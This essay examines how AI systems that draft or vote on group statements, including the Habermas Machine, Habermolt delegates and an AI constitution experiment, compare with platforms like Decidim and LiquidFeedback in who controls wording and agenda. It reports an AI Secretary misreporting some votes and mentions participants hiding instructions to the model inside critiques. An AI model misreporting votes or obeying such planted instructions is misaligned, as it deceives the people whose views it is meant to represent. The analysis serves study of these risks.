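Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, which they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to find common ground between people who disagree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. A group takes about 15 minutes to deal with one question:

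1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predictions to choose which candidates the members see.
3. The members rank these candidates, and the same rule picks a winner.
4. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
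5. The machine uses the critiques, the opinions and the first winner to write revised statements, and the members rank those.
6. The members say whether they prefer the first winner or the best revision.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 as an example of how many candidate statements the machine might write, and names the Schulze method as a possible voting rule. This method compares every pair of statements and picks the one that beats all the others, if there is one. If majority preferences form a cycle, it uses the sizes of the majorities to choose a winner.

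In this system, a member can use her critique to ask for an extra sentence, but she can't put that sentence to a vote. The machine may include it, soften it or leave it out of every revision that the members see.

The critiques do affect the text. Members preferred the revision to the first winner in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. They might have preferred it simply because it came second, so Tessler and colleagues also compared revisions that used the critiques with new statements that ignored them. Members ranked the revisions higher.

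Dissenters seem to gain most from this stage. The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revisions. These are averages over many groups, so a particular member can't learn from them whether the machine used her critique.

### AI delegates that write their own statements

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent people. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and joins discussions on its own. It writes an opinion, ranks a list of statements, and may add a statement if an important position is missing. The site picks the winner by the Schulze method and recalculates the result whenever the list or a ranking changes.

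Habermolt has no rounds, so nobody arranges a series of votes. But when a statement arrives can still matter. The Schulze method needs complete rankings, so the site places each new statement in the middle of every ranking agents have already submitted. Agents can move it up or down later.

Suppose four agents rank statement X above statement Y, and a fifth ranks Y above X. A sixth agent then adds a new statement, N, and ranks it first. The site places N between X and Y in the five existing rankings, so X beats N by four to two and remains the winner. This would happen even if the first five agents' users all liked N best. If N had been on the list from the start and the agents had represented their users correctly, N would have beaten X unanimously.

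This example is an inference from the published rule. The problem would disappear if agents reconsidered their rankings, but there is little sign that they do. Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking for each agent in each deliberation. Users rarely step in either. Only eight of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site had ever revised one. The person who created a deliberation can also close it by hand, and could do so when a statement they favour is ahead.

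### An AI assembly with a powerful secretary

In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) asked AI characters to write a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one language model played five or six debaters and a neutral Secretary. The debaters included a libertarian, a pragmatist and an expert on digital rights. Half the sessions also had an authoritarian called the Hegemon.

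Each debater first drafted three or four articles alone. The Secretary pooled the articles, removed duplicates and hid who had written each one. After the debaters had reacted to the pool and made their final arguments, the Secretary drafted the constitution from those arguments and its own summary of the reactions, without seeing the original proposals again. The debaters then voted for or against each sub-point, and the Secretary counted the votes.

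The debaters could oppose a sub-point but could not propose different wording. Ricaud and Galushko treated the Secretary's draft as the finished constitution, so the votes recorded opinions about the text without changing it. The Secretary also misreported some votes.

Speaking order may have affected the content. The digital rights expert supplied 36 per cent of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a debater, compared with about 15 per cent for each of the other regular debaters. The software ran the characters in alphabetical order by file name, so this expert came first in all 40 sessions. Ricaud and Galushko attribute the expert's high share to going first.

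The order never changed, however, and the expert could also consult documents that the other regular debaters did not have. The Hegemon, which had its own documents but did not speak first, offers a rough check on the effect of documents. It attended half the sessions and supplied 7 per cent of the traceable clauses, or about 14 per cent in the sessions it attended, which is close to the share of the debaters without documents. So access to documents alone probably doesn't explain the expert's influence, although the expert's documents on digital rights were more useful for this task than the Hegemon's texts on authoritarian constitutions.

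### Platforms with a real right to amend

Decidim is open-source software that city governments and other organisations use for public consultations. Decidim's *Amendments* describes how a participant can edit the text of someone else's proposal and submit the edited version, which the original author then accepts or rejects. If the author accepts it, the proposal changes and the earlier versions remain publicly visible. If the author rejects it, the participant may be able to turn the amendment into a separate proposal.

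For each phase, the administrator decides separately whether people can submit amendments, whether authors can respond to them, and whether rejected amendments can become proposals. The administrator can also make amendments visible only to the people who wrote them, so participants can't tell what changes others wanted.

On Decidim's community site, one user described a process in which people first make proposals, then amend them, then vote. If rejected amendments can become proposals during the amendment phase, someone can submit a new proposal after the deadline by disguising it as an amendment. But barring rejected amendments from becoming proposals would remove the only way for members to get around an author who rejects their changes.

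An administrator can also upload a long document for discussion. The software turns its sections into separate proposals, and the administrator checks the division before publishing it, according to Decidim's *Participatory texts*. This gives the administrator power over how the text is grouped, and if participants vote section by section, the position of a heading could decide the result. Administrators can control who may amend or vote on a particular proposal, according to Decidim's *Proposals management*, and Decidim's code lets them merge several proposals into a new one.

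LiquidFeedback gives the operator less to do. Members can suggest changes to someone else's proposal, called an initiative, and mark each suggestion as something the text "should" or "must" include. The initiator decides whether to adopt the suggestions, but LiquidFeedback's *How does it work?* tells members who disagree to start an alternative initiative, which no moderator has to approve. Members then rank the competing initiatives and the status quo in a single vote.

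Without a moderator, the list can fill up with nearly identical proposals. Interaktive Demokratie's *Mission Statement* (2010) explains that the developers chose the Schulze method so that such copies would neither harm nor help the idea they share. This removes one excuse for merging proposals, although members still have to read them all.

The five systems divide the work as follows.

| System | Who words the options | Who selects or merges them | What decides the order |
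|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | The machine | The machine, using predicted rankings; members then rank what it shows them | Rounds that the operator fixes in advance |
| Habermolt | AI delegates | Delegates choose what to add | No series of votes, but arrival time can matter |
| AI lawmaking experiment | The Secretary | The Secretary | The researchers' protocol and the Secretary's numbering |
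| Decidim | Participants or administrators | Authors accept or reject amendments; administrators can merge proposals | Phases that the administrator sets |
| LiquidFeedback | Members who start initiatives | Initiators choose among suggestions; anyone can add a rival text | One ranked vote on a fixed timetable |

### The same two amendments, three different statements

Suppose an AI system drafts a statement for the three tenants that asks the landlord to repair the roof. One tenant moves to add a request for better lighting, and another moves to add a bicycle shed. All three would like to add one request, but they worry that the landlord will ignore a long list. Their rankings are:

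| Member | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Roof and lighting | Roof and shed | All three requests | Roof only |
| Second | Roof and shed | Roof and lighting | All three requests | Roof only |
| Third | Roof and lighting | Roof and shed | Roof only | All three requests |

If the operator puts the lighting to a vote first, it passes unanimously. The tenants then vote on adding the shed as well, and all three say no. If the operator starts with the shed, the shed passes unanimously and the lighting fails. If the operator merges the two amendments to save time, the tenants can only vote for both or neither. The first and second members vote for both, and the statement includes all three requests.

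The roof and lighting version beats each of the others, so it is the Condorcet winner, and no majority cycle is involved. Members who look ahead can get it passed whichever amendment they vote on first. If the shed comes first, the first and third members vote it down because they know the lighting will then pass.

Looking ahead doesn't help them against the merger. All three members prefer either shorter addition to the full list, but neither is on the ballot. The operator has both arranged the agenda and removed options from it. The tenants would need either a right to split the merged amendment, as members of the Swiss parliament can, or a ranked vote on all four versions.

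Merging proposals can seem like a harmless administrative step, especially when software writes the text. Orchidea's *Merge proposals* explains that managers on its commercial platform for collecting proposals choose which ones to combine and can have an AI model draft the new text. An operator trying to include everyone's wishes might give the tenants the three-part statement without noticing that it was no tenant's first choice.

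The Habermas Machine could avoid this mistake. One member might ask for lighting in a critique and another for a shed, but the machine writes many candidates and doesn't have to include both requests in each one. If one candidate adds only the lighting, and the machine predicts the members' rankings correctly, that candidate wins its simulated election. The tenants can't tell from the final text whether either condition was met.

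### Two views of a right to amend

A sceptic would say that amendment rights only move the operator's power from writing the text to arranging the votes. Members write the changes, but somebody still chooses how to group and order them. The members' amendments may even help the operator. In the budget example, if member C had proposed (0.5, 3.5) in good faith, she would have supplied the intermediate step to (0, 0), a budget she likes much less. An operator who wanted (0, 0) would only have had to put the votes in the right order.

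The sceptic can add that a right to amend makes the result look more legitimate than it is. Members who had a chance to change the text may find it harder to complain, even if an author rejected their amendment or an administrator merged it with another.

The opposite view is that a real right to amend reduces the operator's power. A drafter can choose from every possible text, whereas someone who only controls the order must work with the texts on the list. If any tenant can add the small rent cut as an amendment, the chair can no longer get the large one by leaving the small one out. *United for change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) models members who form coalitions around proposals they prefer to the status quo, and identifies conditions under which the process always ends with a proposal that has the largest possible support.

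How much this helps depends on how often the list contains a Condorcet winner. Most of the online polls discussed earlier had one. If votes on amendments are like those polls, the order would usually make no difference under the amendment procedure. But a Condorcet winner may be less common among amendments, because people write them in response to one another and may combine several issues.

Habermolt offers some evidence that letting participants write the options gives better results. In ten deliberations, Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement from the same opinions. Two AI judges assessed how well each statement represented the users, relative to one that a language model had written in one go.

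| Method | How often it beat the one-go statement, first judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates write and rank statements, Schulze method | 62% | 93% |
| Same rankings, different counting rule | 57% | 88% |
| System writes 15 statements, delegates rank them | 24% | 36% |

The source of the options seems to have made a large difference, unlike the counting rule, which made little. But the sample was only ten deliberations, the judges were AI models, and the delegates had weeks to write their statements. The delegates were also AI systems, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about what people would gain from writing amendments.

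A published order also lets outsiders check what the operator did. LiquidFeedback's *Key features* promises rules and timings fixed in advance, recorded votes, and data that people and computers can read. With such records, anyone can recount the result and work out what another order would have produced. It is much harder to check why a language model chose one sentence over another. Tessler and colleagues accept in their 2026 article that this opacity can undermine the legitimacy of the output. However, publishing the order does not by itself prevent manipulation, since knowing the agenda in advance did not protect the flying club from it.

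### Is an AI drafter like a chair who proposes in real time?

The sceptic's case would be strongest if an AI system had the real-time agenda control that Ali and colleagues modelled, which often works even against voters who look ahead. Nobody has tested this with an AI drafter. We can only compare their model's assumptions with the published procedure of the Habermas Machine, so the conclusions here are inferences.

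The machine revises the text after receiving people's votes, and it has more information than a chair normally would because each member also explains what is wrong with the text. The number of rounds is also fixed in advance. Tessler and colleagues used one round of critiques and describe a longer process that would also stop at a predetermined point. A fixed end point helps the chair, provided the members also know it.

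A chair can't steer the outcome far in two rounds, though. In the four-policy example, she needed three rounds to reach her favourite by herself. If the starting point is fixed, the yolk also limits how far she can move the group in each vote.

But the starting point is not fixed here. A chair in the model has to defeat an existing policy with her first proposal, whereas the Habermas Machine's first statement only has to beat other statements that the same machine wrote, and the members cannot reject them all. A biased operator could therefore offer the members only versions of one position. The Schulze method stops near-copies from splitting the vote, but it can't add a missing alternative. The operator would have this power even with a single round, because it comes from control of the list.

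The first winner only partly becomes the next default. The machine uses it as material for the revisions, and the members vote between it and the revision at the end. If that last vote is binding, a majority can reject a worse revision. Tessler and colleagues used the vote to measure which statement people preferred, and another operator could leave it out. The revision would then replace the first statement without having to beat it, which would give the operator more power than the chair has in the model.

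Most statements involve several issues. A text about the voting age can also include positions on civic education, when to make the change, and how confident the group is. With that many issues, there will usually be some change that both the drafter and a majority prefer, as the real-time result requires. Having several issues also makes bias harder to detect. Tessler and colleagues found that 96 per cent of group statements lay within the range of the members' opinions, but they measured this on a single scale from agreement to disagreement. A statement could pass that test and still be biased towards the operator's view on another issue.

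The operator also needs to know what the members want, and the Habermas Machine already contains a model that predicts each member's ranking. The machine uses these predictions to find statements that people will endorse, but a dishonest operator could use them to find the least popular text that would still pass. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) provides separate evidence that such predictions can work. Six language models trained on choices that Brazilian volunteers had made between pairs of policies predicted the volunteers' other choices better than a rule that assumed people always side with their own political camp.

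That is a modest standard, and a plan that depends on narrow votes would need much better predictions. The models in that study are also several generations old, but a newer model isn't necessarily better at this task. The small model that Tessler and colleagues had trained on people's rankings outperformed a larger, newer one that they had not trained. In their 2026 article, they suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them. If everyone could see everyone's predicted ranking, members would also have the information they need to look ahead.

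The theory assumes a chair who wants a particular outcome, whereas the Habermas Machine searches for the statement with the most support and gives each member's predicted ranking equal weight. Tessler and colleagues point out that an operator could change the voting rule to give minorities more influence. An operator could also change it to favour their own position, but nothing in the experiments suggests that anyone did.

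The theory also assumes that preferences stay the same, but here they changed. The gap between the shares of members who agreed and disagreed with a position grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that reached unanimity rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. A drafter who can change what people want has an influence that the chairs in these models lack. Tessler and colleagues looked for signs that slanted statements had caused the shifts and found no significant relationship.

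In a much larger group, the operator would also choose how to divide the participants. The 2026 article proposes splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. Residents could inspect the text at every stage, which makes the process easier to check. But whoever assigns people to tables could affect the result, because a view that is common in the whole group could lose at every table if its supporters are spread thinly. Plott and Merlob used a similar division into subcommittees to steer groups towards a target.

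### Do AI voters vote strategically?

AI delegates that vote on amendments might look ahead to defend their users, or they might exploit other voters. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a test with 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five options. The language model receives its own ranking of the options, the other four ballots and the voting rule, then submits a ballot.

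The model can get a better result by misreporting its preferences in 300 of the elections, but not in the other 300. A program tries every possible ballot, so the researchers know the best answer in advance. They planned to collect 9,600 responses by testing four models with four sets of instructions, some encouraging honesty and others strategy.

So far they have reported only baseline scores for judging those responses. An honest voter never gains from misreporting, while a perfect strategist succeeds in all 300 elections where misreporting can help. A voter who picks a ballot at random succeeds in 22 per cent of them, ranging from 13 to 30 per cent depending on the voting rule. A language model would have to do clearly better than that to show any skill. The benchmark therefore doesn't yet show whether AI voters are strategic, and because each election has only one round of voting, it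 can't show whether they look ahead through a series of votes.

Other studies suggest that AI voters may not vote consistently for the views they are supposed to represent, which is a more basic problem. In Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies, the Hegemon was meant to oppose the others. One model family's version voted against 94 per cent of the provisions, while two families' versions voted for all of them. In one deliberation on Habermolt, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase, although nearly all those agents had substantial notes on their users. If delegates express their model's tendencies, an operator who knows the model can predict the votes without knowing the users.

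*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) also cites earlier work showing that language models' votes can depend on the order in which options appear on the ballot. This order is separate from the order of the votes, so it would give an operator another way to influence AI delegates. The effect may be weaker in current models, since the same work found that more powerful models were more consistent.

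People can respond strategically to an AI drafter too. Revisions in the Habermas Machine give the minority more than its proportional weight, so a member might exaggerate an objection to move the text closer to her view. She could also hide instructions to the language model in her critique. Gudiño-Rosero has simulated this kind of attack with data from a British deliberation.

None of these studies varied the order of votes on an AI draft while keeping the voters and the amendments the same, as Levine and Plott did with their laboratory agendas. Tessler and colleagues have published their experimental data, including people's rankings of the candidate statements. Researchers could use these rankings to calculate how often a different order or grouping of the statements would have produced a different winner.
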